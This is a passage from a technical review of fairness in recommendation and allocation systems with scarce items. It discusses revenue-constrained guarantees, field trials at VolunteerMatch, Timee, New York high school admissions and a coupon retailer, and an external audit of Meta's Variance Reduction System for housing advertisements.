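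They also added a parameter that moves the system from one objective to the other, and tested it in simulation. The parameter has the same purpose as the fairness weight of Tanaka and colleagues, but it changes the system's objective.

### Guarantees for sellers and buyers

Job and dating platforms usually judge recommendations by matches. A shop also has to consider its revenue. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations*, maximize revenue subject to a guarantee for each side:

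$$\max_x \text{Rev}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad O_i(x)\ge \delta^I O_i(f^I),\qquad O_j(x)\ge\delta^U O_j(f^U).$$

$O_i$ is what item $i$ gets, and $O_j$ is what users of type $j$ get. The policy $f^I$ is the fairest for items, for example the max-min policy, and $f^U$ gives every user their favourite item. If both δ's are zero, the platform maximizes revenue. If $\delta^U$ is 0.8, every type of user must get at least 80% of what their favourite item would give them.

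The coupon example shows how such a guarantee differs from the fairness weight. Suppose each user's expected reward is also their benefit, so that users 1, 2 and 3 could get at most 250, 280 and 100. Full OPLS gives them 80%, 100% and 60% of these amounts, so a guarantee of 60% does not reduce total reward. A guarantee of 70% reduces it by 35, or 6.5%. The platform can meet this guarantee by swapping the coupons of users 2 and 3 in one round out of four, which raises user 3's average to 70. To do this with the fairness weight, the platform would have to set the weight below about 0.31 and would lose at least 100 in total reward.

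Unlike the other studies, Chen and colleagues also consider a platform that doesn't know at first what its users will buy. If it rarely shows an item, it has too little evidence to tell whether it is treating the item fairly. Their algorithm starts with loose guarantees, tightens them as its estimates improve, and shows some items at random to collect data.

In the version that shows one item at a time, the share of random recommendations falls slowly. With 30 items, their formula still makes about a quarter of recommendations random at the 2,000th visit. This is acceptable when items never run out, as in their model, but with scarce coupons, each random recommendation could use up a unit that someone else needed.

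The researchers tested the algorithm on Amazon reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery, with 30 items, five types of user and 2,000 simulated visits. Each visitor saw up to three items. They drew the items' revenues at random and used relevance scores from the reviews to estimate purchases. With both guarantees at 20%, the platform lost no more than 10% of its revenue. FairRec and another method for fairness to both sides lost about 38%, although neither takes revenue into account.

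Users did well under most methods because, in this dataset, the items that earn the platform the most tend to be ones users like. The test therefore shows little about how much the platform would lose by treating users fairly when their interests conflict with its own, as they do for the 70% coupon.

### When more than one item is shown

Whether fairness to sellers makes recommendations worse for buyers depends partly on the length of the list. Greenwood and colleagues found that the loss to buyers is small when tastes are diverse, but their model shows each user only one item. *Equity by Design?* tested this result with lists of one, five and ten items, using film ratings, Amazon reviews and synthetic data. In these tests, the system had to show every seller's item at least a minimum number of times.

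With one recommendation per person, buyers lost almost no relevance even when the guaranteed minimum was as high as possible. With ten, they lost 15% to 25%. The first recommendation can be close to a buyer's favourite, but the later ones have to come from further down their list, and the losses add up. Halving the guaranteed minimum reduced the loss, and with 500 buyers, 500 sellers and ten recommendations, buyers then kept about 95% of the relevance they could have had.

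Part of the contrast comes from how much the guarantee requires. The film data has 943 people and 1,680 films. If each person sees one film, at least 737 films get no viewers, so the highest possible minimum is zero and the guarantee requires nothing. With ten films each, it can require up to five showings of every film. If the researchers used the full Amazon and synthetic datasets, these are better tests because they have as many sellers as buyers. With one recommendation per person, full fairness then means showing each seller's item exactly once, and buyers still lost very little.

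The study also simulated sales with limited stock. Each buyer bought a recommended item with a probability equal to its relevance score, and items that sold became unavailable to later buyers. A moderate fairness guarantee for sellers, at roughly 30% to 60% of the maximum, often raised the share of items sold, because without it the lists sent too many buyers to the same few items, which soon sold out.

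The same simulations showed a gain in sales value, but this is much weaker evidence. As the researchers point out, they assumed that less popular items were worth more, so showing those items more often naturally raised the total.

They also looked at groups of buyers with similar tastes. When the system maximized average relevance, or the relevance for the worst-off individual, some groups got 20% to 40% less relevant recommendations than others. To reduce this gap, the researchers minimized the average loss of the worst-off groups, with a setting that controls how many groups are included in that average. Several tests used a setting of 0.95, which, with 18 groups or fewer, minimizes the loss of only the worst-off group. The method narrowed the gap with little effect on overall relevance.

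### What offline tests leave out

Most of these simulations use the same scores to choose recommendations and to judge them. In the sales simulation, a high relevance score makes the system recommend an item and also makes the buyer likely to buy it. If the scores are wrong, the results still look good. Li and colleagues' test has the same problem, because the utility their method preserves is the existing recommender's prediction.

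Mashayekhi and colleagues avoided this by checking their recommendations against real applications, but that introduces a different bias. People can apply only for vacancies they have come across, so recommending a suitable vacancy that someone never saw counts as a mistake. This penalizes methods that direct people to little-known vacancies, so the real loss in accuracy from spreading applicants may be smaller than the measured one. The KuaiRec data largely avoids both problems because it contains responses to nearly every video, but its stock limits are invented.

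None of the datasets records real stock running out. This matters particularly for OPLS, because its extended version must forecast which items will sell out. In the simulations, the researchers control the stock and the stream of visitors. A real shop also has deliveries, returns and sudden changes in demand, and its customers may come back later for something they couldn't get.

A simulation also needs an assumption about how many people will follow a recommendation. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulates recommendations for New York City's high school admissions, in which students rank programmes and an algorithm assigns each student a place. The researchers can accurately reproduce the algorithm's results from the rankings, but they had to assume how many students would change their rankings in response to recommendations.

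One study simulated recommending to each student every nearby, high-performing programme where the student had at least a 99% chance of a place. The more students followed the advice, the more steeply acceptance rates fell. In a later trial, 16.4% of students who received recommendations ranked one of the recommended programmes, while 10.5% of similar students who received none ranked a programme that the system would have recommended to them. The recommendations therefore changed the choices of roughly six in a hundred recipients, an effect that could not be measured from old admissions records.

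Even an accurate prediction of behaviour may not measure what is good for the user. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, modelled how people decide whether to apply for a job. Suppose that an application succeeds with probability $p$, and that $\Delta$ is how far the job's appeal exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile. The value to the job seeker of seeing the vacancy is then

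$$\Gamma = p\,\sigma\log\!\left(1+e^{\Delta/\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much individual tastes vary. The probability of applying depends only on $\Delta$ and $\sigma$. Two vacancies with the same $\Delta$ therefore attract applications equally often, but if one has a 50% chance of success and the other 10%, the first is worth five times as much to the job seeker. A recommender trained to predict applications would rank them equally.

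Using data from two randomized experiments with the French public employment service, Bied and colleagues estimated that ranking jobs by predicted applications came fairly close to the best ranking for job seekers, while ranking only by stated preferences or only by predicted hires did much worse. The coupon platform's ranking is likely to be further from the best one for customers, because its expected reward isn't meant to predict what they gain.

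Their model also treats a person's chance of being hired as fixed, regardless of how many others apply. That chance falls when a recommender sends many people to the same vacancy, so the ranking that is best for one job seeker may be poor if the platform uses it for everybody.

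## Field experiments with scarce opportunities

Field experiments can measure how people respond to recommendations, which simulations have to assume. None of the four trials in this section tests the fairness weight. Three of them limit how often a platform shows a scarce opportunity, either with a cap or by moving it down the list once somebody takes it. The fourth personalises coupons under a fixed budget and has no fairness rule.

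Scarcity makes such trials difficult to run. In an ordinary A/B test, a company gives a random half of its users a new version of its system and compares the two halves. With 100 jobs, each half would normally get 50. If the new version helps its users apply faster, they might get 60 and the others 40. The new version would appear to be 50% better, although the number of people with jobs had not changed. Two of the trials avoided this by changing the system for a whole region and comparing it with another region where nothing changed, but this leaves very few regions to compare.

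### Moving volunteer work down the list

VolunteerMatch, a large website that has since merged with Idealist, listed volunteering opportunities near a visitor's home, sorted by distance and by how recently organisations had posted them. According to Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits*, everyone in the same zip code saw the same list in the same order, so people mostly applied to the opportunities at the top. Some organisations got more volunteers than they could use, while others got none.

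In *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm*, Manshadi et al. replaced this list with a ranking called SmartSort. It scores each opportunity out of 10 and lowers the score for seven days after a sign-up. One sign-up cuts a score of 10 to about 9.5.

They chose the size of this penalty partly by looking at two zip codes in the Dallas area. VolunteerMatch shows 25 opportunities per page. In the centre of Dallas, the 25th best opportunity scores 9.81 on average, so one scoring 9.5 drops off the first page and another that is almost as close replaces it. On the outskirts, the 25th best scores 9.33, so an opportunity scoring 9.5 moves down a few places but stays on the first page. A penalty more than twice as large would cut the score to 8.7 and push the opportunity off the first page there too. Its replacement could be six miles away, and the visitor might not sign up for anything.

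The idea of a penalty comes from a theoretical model in which each opportunity has a target number of sign-ups. A sign-up counts as 1 until the opportunity reaches its target, and after that as $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The platform multiplies each opportunity's appeal to the visitor by

$$\psi(x) = 1-(1-\gamma)\,e^{\min\{x,1\}-1},$$

where $x$ is the number of sign-ups so far divided by the target. At $\gamma = 1$ every sign-up counts equally, so $\psi$ is always 1 and the platform ranks by appeal alone. At $\gamma = 0$, $\psi$ starts at 0.63 and falls to 0 as the opportunity reaches its target. When the targets are large, an idealised version of this method earns at least $(e-1+\gamma)/e$ of what a planner who knew all the future visitors could earn. This is 63% at $\gamma = 0$ and 82% at $\gamma = 0.5$. No method without that knowledge can guarantee more.

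Like the fairness weight, $\gamma$ runs from 0 to 1, but it changes what the platform tries to maximize. The penalty also grows as an opportunity receives sign-ups, whereas OPLS subtracts the same average no matter how many units have been allocated. SmartSort uses a simpler penalty, and the field trials tested only one penalty size.

Manshadi et al. tested SmartSort in Dallas–Fort Worth in the summer of 2022, with Houston as the comparison, and in Southern California in early 2023, with San Francisco and San Jose as the comparisons. In each test they compared ten weeks under SmartSort with ten earlier weeks. The table gives weekly averages for California.

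| | Southern California, before | Southern California, with SmartSort | San Francisco and San Jose, before | San Francisco and San Jose, same later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 1,259 | 1,504 (+19.5%) | 545 | 656 (+20.4%) |
| Opportunities with at least one sign-up | 851 | 1,035 (+21.6%) | 359 | 404 (+12.7%) |

Volunteering picks up in the new year, so it grew in both regions. Growth in the comparison region serves as an estimate of growth without SmartSort. Relative to that estimate, SmartSort left the number of sign-ups almost unchanged and raised the number of opportunities with at least one sign-up by nearly 9%. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch’s Search Algorithm* estimates an increase of about 8% in both trials. If the effect were similar nationwide, 30,000 sign-ups a year would go to opportunities that would otherwise have had no volunteers. VolunteerMatch made SmartSort its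 default ranking.

The trials give weaker evidence on total sign-ups than on how evenly sign-ups are spread. In California, the estimated effect on the total is a 1% fall, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 14%, so the trial could have missed a sizeable loss. The figures also leave out the 1% of opportunities with the most sign-ups in each region, and a penalty on popular opportunities should affect these most. The rise in the number of opportunities with at least one sign-up is statistically significant only after adjusting for each week's total, so the best-supported finding is that a given number of sign-ups reached more opportunities.

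Most of the gain came from opportunities that got exactly one sign-up in a week. Popular opportunities grew more slowly than they would have otherwise. The number of opportunities with three or more sign-ups rose by 7% in Southern California and by 43% in San Francisco and San Jose.

Relative to Houston, the number of opportunities with a sign-up rose by 13% in densely populated Dallas zip codes, and total sign-ups rose by 1%. In the rest of Dallas, the number of opportunities with a sign-up rose by 4% and total sign-ups fell by 4%. The differences between the two areas could be due to chance, but they fit the reasoning behind the size of the penalty. Where there are few alternatives, moving a popular opportunity down the list is more likely to lose the volunteer.

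This is item-side fairness, since it concerns the organisations looking for volunteers. The measure treats an organisation that needs 20 people the same as one that needs one, once each has one sign-up. Manshadi et al. measured nothing about the volunteers except whether they signed up. Some volunteers probably benefited by avoiding oversubscribed opportunities. Daniela Saban, one of the researchers, told Stanford that if 50 people sign up for something that needs one volunteer, 49 will be disappointed. Other volunteers may have travelled further for work they liked less.

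### Sending workers to unfilled shifts

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) studied Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts in restaurants, shops and warehouses. Workers save job descriptions they like, such as kitchen work at a particular restaurant, and get a notification whenever the employer posts a shift. The first worker to apply gets it. Timee recommends 16 jobs at a time for workers to save. Its existing system, a greedy policy, chose the 16 each worker was most likely to save.

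Saving a job is useful only if the employer posts shifts that are still open when the worker applies. The greedy system ignored how many shifts an employer posted and how many workers had already saved the job. Popular jobs with few shifts could therefore collect long lists of interested workers, while employers with many unfilled shifts got too little attention. Sekiya and colleagues compare this to an online shop recommending attractive products that tend to be out of stock.

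One remedy is a fixed quota, under which the system recommends each job to at most 25 workers per round. Another is a quota based on need, under which each job gets 50 points for every place its employer offered in the last round and another 125 for every place left unfilled. The system then divides the recommendations in proportion to points. For example, a job whose employer filled six of ten places gets 1,000 points, and so twice as many recommendations as a job whose employer filled all ten, which gets 500.

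Applying need-based quotas exactly is too slow for a platform with over a million active users, because the system has to build workers' lists one at a time and track what remains of each quota. Timee instead tested a version that replaces the quotas with cut-offs, computed in advance, for how far down a list each job can appear. Suppose three jobs have 50, 30 and 20 points. Leaving aside a limit on very high scores, the job with 50 points can appear anywhere in a worker's list, the one with 30 only in the first half and the one with 20 only in the first fifth. Within these limits, each worker gets the jobs they are most likely to save. A job loses points as it receives recommendations, so an employer who gets too little attention in one round tends to get more in the next.

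Sekiya and colleagues first simulated these rules with 1,000 workers and 838 jobs, using data from Hokkaido. They counted a job as active if its employer offered at least one place every ten rounds on average.

| Rule | Workers looking for a shift who found one | Places filled | Recommendations per active job | Recommendations per inactive job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 57.6% | 67.4% | about 19 | about 19 |
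| Fixed quota | 64.2% | 75.3% | about 19 | about 19 |
| Need-based quota | 69.5% | 81.4% | 36.8 | 1.8 |
| Cut-off points (tested live) | 70.0% | 82.2% | 35.8 | 2.8 |

The fixed quota spread recommendations most evenly across jobs, while the need-based rules concentrated them even more than the greedy system did. The Gini index of how often a recommender shows each item would therefore rank the fixed quota best, although fewer people found work under it than under the need-based rules. The need-based rules did comparatively poorly for employers who offered few places and much better for those who offered many.

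The 70% depends on the number of workers and jobs chosen for the simulation, so it isn't a forecast of the real job-finding rate. The simulation also assumes that workers respond to a recommendation the same way however often they have seen it.

From 12 January to 11 February 2026, Timee used the new rule for everyone in Aomori prefecture, which was chosen at random, and kept the old one in neighbouring Iwate. Relative to Iwate, Aomori gained about nine matches per day between workers and shifts. The number of jobs that workers saved didn't change significantly, nor did the share of places filled, which was already 84–85% in both prefectures.

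This is weak evidence because the trial covered only one treated prefecture and one for comparison, and Sekiya and colleagues advise caution for that reason. The gain in matches is statistically significant, but the calculation only allows for day-to-day variation. The trial can't rule out that something else affected one prefecture that month, such as a large employer taking on extra staff. The comparison period before the change was also only ten days, immediately after the New Year holiday.

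The rise in matches is also hard to reconcile with the unchanged share of places filled. Each prefecture had just under 10,000 shifts over the 41 days studied, or roughly 240 a day. If each shift had one place and the number of shifts hadn't changed, nine extra matches a day would have raised the share filled by almost four percentage points. The estimated change is a fall of 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4. Employers in Aomori may have posted more shifts, whether or not because of the new rule. Or workers may have used recommendations to find shifts that someone would have filled anyway.

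Sekiya and colleagues expect the share of places filled to rise more slowly than the number of recommendations, because workers build up their lists of saved jobs over time. In a simulated switch from the old rule to the new one, about 60% of the eventual gain in job-finding had appeared after 25 rounds and 85% after 75. This could explain why a one-month trial found no change, but not why matches rose.

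Data on more than 800,000 individual recommendations give some evidence of how the new rule works. Workers were 0.5 percentage points more likely to save a job recommended by the new rule than one recommended by the old greedy rule, even though the greedy rule was designed to maximize the chance of a save. One likely reason is variety. Workers were less likely to save a job they had already seen, and they had seen the recommended job on an average of 1.19 earlier days under the new rule, compared with 1.35 under the old one. Workers who saved a job were also slightly more likely to get a shift from it under the new rule. These results still come from the same two prefectures, so the large number of recommendations doesn't make up for having only two places to compare.

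The trial measured the number of matches but not who got them, so the result would not change if the same experienced workers took all the extra shifts. Sekiya and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure job quality or the effects on different types of worker.

### Caps on school recommendations

In New York, the scarce items are places at good high schools, and the aim is fairness to students. Chiang and colleagues wanted to help applicants from middle schools that rarely send students to high-performing high schools. In the 2024–25 data, 88% of the students they could help were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches, compared with 73% of students overall.

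The city tells applicants which programmes they have at least a 99% chance of getting into. In the simulation mentioned earlier, the naive advice recommends every such programme that is nearby and high-performing. When the researchers assumed that 20% of students would put one recommended programme at the top of their list, 7 of the 56 programmes accepted fewer than 80% of the applicants who were supposedly almost certain of a place. When they assumed 50%, 15 programmes fell below that level.

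Students with the fewest options suffered most. At 20%, only 51.6% of students with a single suitable programme nearby got into the programme they tried, compared with 91.3% of those with five or more. Students with one option tend to live in the same areas, so the advice sends them to the same programme.

Chiang and colleagues prevent this by capping the number of students to whom they recommend each programme. They work out the caps from the previous year's applications. Each cap starts high enough to include every eligible student. They then allocate the recommendations, simulate students following some of them, and run the city's matching algorithm. If a programme rejects too many applicants who had a 99% chance of admission, they lower its cap. Changing one cap affects who gets recommendations to the other programmes, so they repeat the process until every programme meets the target.

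The caps don't determine which students get the recommendations, so Chiang and colleagues choose the allocation with the largest sum of the square roots of the number of recommendations each student gets. Giving two recommendations to one student adds about 1.41 to the sum, while giving one each to two students adds 2, so the method spreads them as widely as it can. They prove that any formula in which each extra recommendation to the same student counts for less than the one before gives the same set of best allocations.

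The next table compares three approaches in the simulation, with 20% of students following the advice and a target acceptance rate of 80%.

| Approach | Recommendations | Students who got at least one | Accepted, among those who tried a recommended programme | Students who got a place at one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
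| Caps, with recommendations spread widely | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The last approach placed 9% more students than the naive approach, with 39% fewer recommendations. The acceptance rate rose from 51.6% to 76.2% for students with one suitable programme nearby, and from 91.3% to 95.8% for those with five or more.

Fairer recommendations did not reduce the overall benefit here because a student can take only one place, so a first recommendation to a student with few options does more good than another one to a student who already has several. For example, at Bronx Latin, the only suitable school in the Bronx, spreading recommendations widely raised the number of places for students from areas with no other suitable programme from 9 to 25. Students elsewhere who were also eligible for Bronx Latin got 611 places at other recommended programmes, up from 517.

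The live trial in autumn 2025 was much smaller, covering 15 programmes. The researchers set cautious caps so that acceptance rates would stay at 95% or more even if 40% of students followed the recommendations. They randomly assigned middle schools to have all, half or none of their eligible students receive recommendations, which the school system emailed to parents. This gave 444 treated and 822 control applicants. The researchers also ran the same allocation for the control students, without sending emails, to find out which programmes they would have been recommended.

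16.4% of treated applicants ranked a recommended programme, against 10.5% of the control group. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.011), which is good evidence that the emails changed what students applied for. The evidence that they changed where students got places is weaker. 5.6% of treated applicants (25 students) and 3.3% of control applicants (27 students) got places at these programmes. The p-value for this difference is 0.071 with an adjustment for borough and school size, and 0.104 without it.

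No treated applicant was rejected by a recommended programme, but only 25 could have been, because the others who ranked such a programme got a place they preferred. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 11%. In the control group, only 1 of 28 was rejected, so there was little rejection to prevent.

The trial also can't show whether the caps prevent crowding, because no group received uncapped advice. About 73 treated students ranked a recommended programme. Spread over 15 programmes, they were probably too few to crowd any programme even without caps. The evidence that naive advice crowds programmes, and that it hurts students with few options most, comes entirely from the simulation.

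When Chiang and colleagues recalculated the caps using applications from the year of the trial, those for 4 of the 15 programmes fell to zero. Demand for these programmes had risen so much that they could not meet the 95% target even without extra recommendations. Recommendations with caps based on last year's applications could therefore mislead students if the city sent them to many more people.

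Better recommendations also can't create more places. If every eligible student had followed the advice in 2024–25, the caps would have allowed 873 of 4,982 to get into one of the 15 programmes. Only 42 got in that year. Some of the extra students would take places from applicants with a lower chance of admission, whom the method doesn't protect. So the approach is fairer to students from the chosen middle schools but may disadvantage some other students.

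### Finer targeting of coupons

The coupon trial involved far more people than the other three. In *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025) worked with a US home-decor retailer that emails each customer a daily coupon for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off. The coupons don't run out, but the retailer has a daily budget for discounts, so a bigger discount for one customer leaves less for the others.

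Their rule predicts the probability $q(x,v)$ that a customer with description $x$ will buy something if offered discount $v$. It then picks the discount with the highest value of

$$(1-\lambda v)\,q(x,v).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is the expected revenue from an order of a standard size. If the discounts would exceed the budget, an employee raises $\lambda$. The difference $\lambda - 1$ is the shadow price of a dollar of discount.

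For example, suppose Dana has a 2% chance of buying if offered 10% off and a 2.1% chance if offered 20% off. Eli's chances are 1% and 1.5%. At $\lambda = 1$, the rule offers Dana 10% off and Eli 20% off, because the bigger discount barely raises Dana's chance of buying. If the budget is tight enough to push $\lambda$ above 2.5, Eli also gets only 10% off.

In May and June 2024, the retailer randomly split 20 million customers between this rule and its existing one, which grouped customers mainly by how long they had been customers and how much they spent, and gave everyone in a group roughly the same discount. The retailer adjusted $\lambda$ every day so that both rules had the same discount budget. Over 11 days, the new rule led to 4.5% more revenue and 5.6% more profit. Since the budgets were equal, the gain came from choosing more carefully who got which discount.

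Baek and colleagues reported that the retailer sent 11.6% more coupons for 12% off, 3.4% fewer for 15% off and 2.9% more for 20% off. Revenue from orders using the 12% coupons tripled, which suggests that the rule sent those coupons to people who would have bought anyway. The biggest discounts mostly went to customers who often opened the retailer's emails and used coupons.

They didn't assess whether this was fair. They describe the customers by their shopping behaviour, not by income, age or other characteristics that would show whether some groups did worse. In effect, the rule charges people more if they are willing to pay more. Whether that is unfair depends on who those people are. The rule could favour people on low incomes who need a discount to afford something, or people with enough free time to look for one.

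One feature of the rule could stop the same people from losing every time, as user 3 does under full OPLS in the coupon example. Customers who recently received a big discount are less likely to respond to another, so the rule tends to offer them a smaller one next. But this does little for customers whose purchases hardly depend on discounts, because they rarely get a big one.

The trial suggests that going back to the old, less personalised rule would reduce revenue by about 4.3%. Giving everyone the same chance of each discount would probably reduce it more, because the old rule already did some targeting. During the trial, the retailer gave 150,000 customers a random discount of 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% each day, which Baek and colleagues used to study how past discounts affect purchases. The retailer could estimate the loss from equal chances by comparing this group's revenue with that of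 the other customers, after allowing for differences in the discount budget.

### What counts as fair and as a loss

The four trials measure different things, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate of what fairness costs.

| Trial | Intended to be fairer to | Evidence of fairness | What would count as a loss | Result for that measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VolunteerMatch | Organisations | 8% more opportunities with a sign-up | Fewer total sign-ups | No significant change |
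| Timee | Employers with unfilled shifts | Fewer jobs with very few recommendations | Fewer matches | About nine more a day |
| New York schools | Students from certain middle schools | 5.6% got a place at a recommended programme, against 3.3% | Rejections of students told they were almost certain of a place | 0 of 25, against 1 of 28 |
| Coupons | Nobody in particular | None | Lower revenue | 4.5% higher |

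The price of fairness, as Bertsimas and colleagues define it, compares a fair allocation with the best possible total. These trials instead compare a new system with an old one, which may have been far from the best. VolunteerMatch used to rank opportunities by distance and recency, and Timee ranked jobs by how likely workers were to save them. Neither system accounted for whether an opportunity already had enough people, so a better system could reduce waste. A platform that has already removed this waste may have to give up more to become fairer.

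The fairness weight would also change a platform in the opposite direction from these trials. VolunteerMatch and Timee started with rankings that ignored other users' demand and changed them to account for it. In the OPLS rule, this is more like raising β from 0, whereas Tanaka and colleagues seem to propose lowering it from 1 for fairness. The trials are therefore evidence that moving away from a greedy policy can help neglected items without a clear loss, but not that moving back towards one would help users.

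Three of the trials also weight every sign-up, shift or school place equally, regardless of its value to the person who gets it. Bied and colleagues show why this matters in their experiments with French job seekers, which compared ways of ranking jobs without limiting how often each job appeared. In the first experiment, people responded better to recommendations that combined their preferences with their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on either alone. The New York recommendations considered students' chances of admission and travel times but not their interests. Surveyed families who hadn't added a recommended programme most often said its subject didn't match the student's interests.

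## Equal access for groups under a fixed budget

An advertisement with a fixed budget is scarce much like a coupon, because each showing uses part of the budget and leaves less for reaching other people. People who never see an advertisement for a flat may miss a chance of a home. Since 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had to keep the audience for housing advertisements in the US close to a target mix by sex and race. This requirement is a version of group parity, one of several ways to measure fairness between users, and outside researchers have measured some of its drawbacks.

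### The housing settlement

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the government alleged that Meta's algorithms for selecting who saw housing advertisements relied partly on characteristics the Act protects, such as race and sex. An advertiser can ask for a broad audience and still reach mostly one group, because the platform favours the people it predicts will click.

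The two sides settled at once. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but paid a $115,054 penalty, the highest the Act allowed. It stopped using a tool that sent housing advertisements to people resembling a chosen set of users, and it agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). When Meta launched VRS, its vice president of civil rights, Roy Austin Jr., said its purpose was to help "advance the equitable distribution of ads" (quoted in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts*).

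VRS compares two mixes of people. One is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta. The other is the audience that actually gets the advertisement. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the gap, which the settlement calls variance:

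$$\text{variance}=\tfrac12\sum_g\big|E_g-D_g\big|.$$

$D_g$ is group $g$'s share of the times Meta showed this advertisement. $E_g$ is the group's share of all the advertisements that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days. If $E_g$ is 50% for both men and women, but women receive 60% of the showings, the variance is 10%, and moving a tenth of the showings from women to men would close the gap.

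The target therefore depends on how much people use Meta's apps. If men are half of the eligible audience but get only 40% of all ad showings, a housing ad meets the target exactly when 40% of its showings go to men.

To change the mix, VRS adjusts bids. Whenever a user is due to see an advertisement, Meta holds an auction in which each advertisement's value is

$$\text{bid}\times\text{estimated chance of a click or other action}+\text{quality score}.$$

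Suppose a housing advertisement bids $2 for a click, and Meta estimates that Maria will click with probability 3% and Tom with probability 2%. Without quality scores, the advertisement is worth 6 cents in Maria's auction and 4 cents in Tom's. If the best competing advertisement is worth 5 cents in both auctions, only Maria sees the housing advertisement. If men are underrepresented among the people who have seen it so far, VRS can multiply the bid for Tom by 1.3, so the advertisement is worth 5.2 cents and wins his auction.

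VRS adjusts the bid without looking up Tom's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of each user and the latest measurement of the gap to decide whether to raise or lower the bid, having learned from past data which is likely to narrow the gap. Meta measures the gap using the sex that users report and an estimate of race from their surnames and zip codes. Unlike the fairness weight β, VRS tracks who has received the item so far and adjusts its bids when a group falls behind.

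The Justice Department and Meta agreed in January 2023 on targets for housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times. By the end of that year, the variance by sex had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of these advertisements, and the variance by estimated race had to meet the same limit for 81.0%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance, and the agreement put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026.

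### What the correction cost

Imana and colleagues tested VRS as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which switches VRS on, and once undeclared. Because Meta may reject undeclared housing advertisements, they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service instead of housing. They expected Meta to show the hair product mostly to Black women and golf mostly to white men.

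Each copy had a $20 budget for 24 hours and was shown about 1,500 times. The audiences had equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, taken from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. Six advertisements, each tested separately for race and sex with three audiences per test, made 36 pairs. The two copies in each pair went to different people so that they wouldn't bid against each other, so competition from other advertisers could have affected individual pairs.

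VRS reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, and VRS narrowed some of the gaps by sex further.

These figures probably make VRS look somewhat better than it is. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements that ran with VRS. The test therefore compares VRS with its own average. It shows that VRS brought very different advertisements to nearly the same mix, but it would not have revealed a consistent error in that mix.

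With VRS on, the same $20 also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, since reaching a tenth fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by about 11%.

With VRS, advertisers reached a smaller audience for the same budget, and people who would otherwise have seen the advertisement missed it. Meta collects the same $20 with or without VRS if the budget is spent. Advertisers can't see how much of their audience they lose, because Meta bids on their behalf and doesn't report how VRS changes the bids.

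### Meeting the target without helping anyone

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, without benefiting anyone else. Suppose equal numbers of women and men are eligible to see an advertisement, and it reaches 600 women and 400 men, once each. Reaching 500 of each would close the gap, but so would reaching 400 of each. In the second case, 200 fewer women see the advertisement and no more men do, yet the variance is zero.

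Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs with the hair-product advertisement. In four of them, both groups got less exposure with VRS. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure without a matching gain for the other. The test was small and used an advertisement chosen to produce a large gap, so it shows that levelling down can happen but not how common it is among housing advertisements.

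The settlement's measure uses only shares, so it can't detect levelling down. It also counts showings instead of people, so, as the researchers point out, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance by sex.

The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, for which Meta publishes data on spending and showings. The target for race lets 19% of advertisements miss the 10% limit. If those were the largest advertisements, they would account for 79% of all showings, compared with about 19% if Meta chose them at random. The researchers have no evidence that Meta leaves out large advertisements, but the agreement would allow it.

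Guidehouse would not have found the higher costs, because it had no information about cost and ran no test advertisements of its own. It recalculated the variance from totals that Meta gave it for each advertisement. Meta had proposed the firm and paid it, with the department's consent.

### Splitting the budget

The researchers then tried a much simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In another 36 comparisons with a single $20 campaign under VRS, the split campaigns nearly always reached more Black people, more white people, more men and more women, at a lower cost per person.

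So at least part of the 12% increase in cost came from how Meta built VRS. The experiment compared the split budget only with VRS, so it didn't measure how much fairness would still cost relative to an advertisement with no correction. Equal budgets also don't guarantee reaching equal numbers of people in each group, since some groups are more expensive to reach.

Most advertisers couldn't split their budgets by race themselves because they don't know the race of the people in their audience. The settlement also bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target ads by protected characteristics. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets for advertisers, using the estimates of race it already makes for VRS. They also suggest measuring people reached instead of showings, requiring that VRS not reduce the total, and having Meta bear part of the cost.

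### Rides to court

Splitting a budget equally is harder to justify when one group costs more to help. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) studied free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. People who miss a court date can be arrested and jailed for weeks, and some miss it because they have no way to get there.

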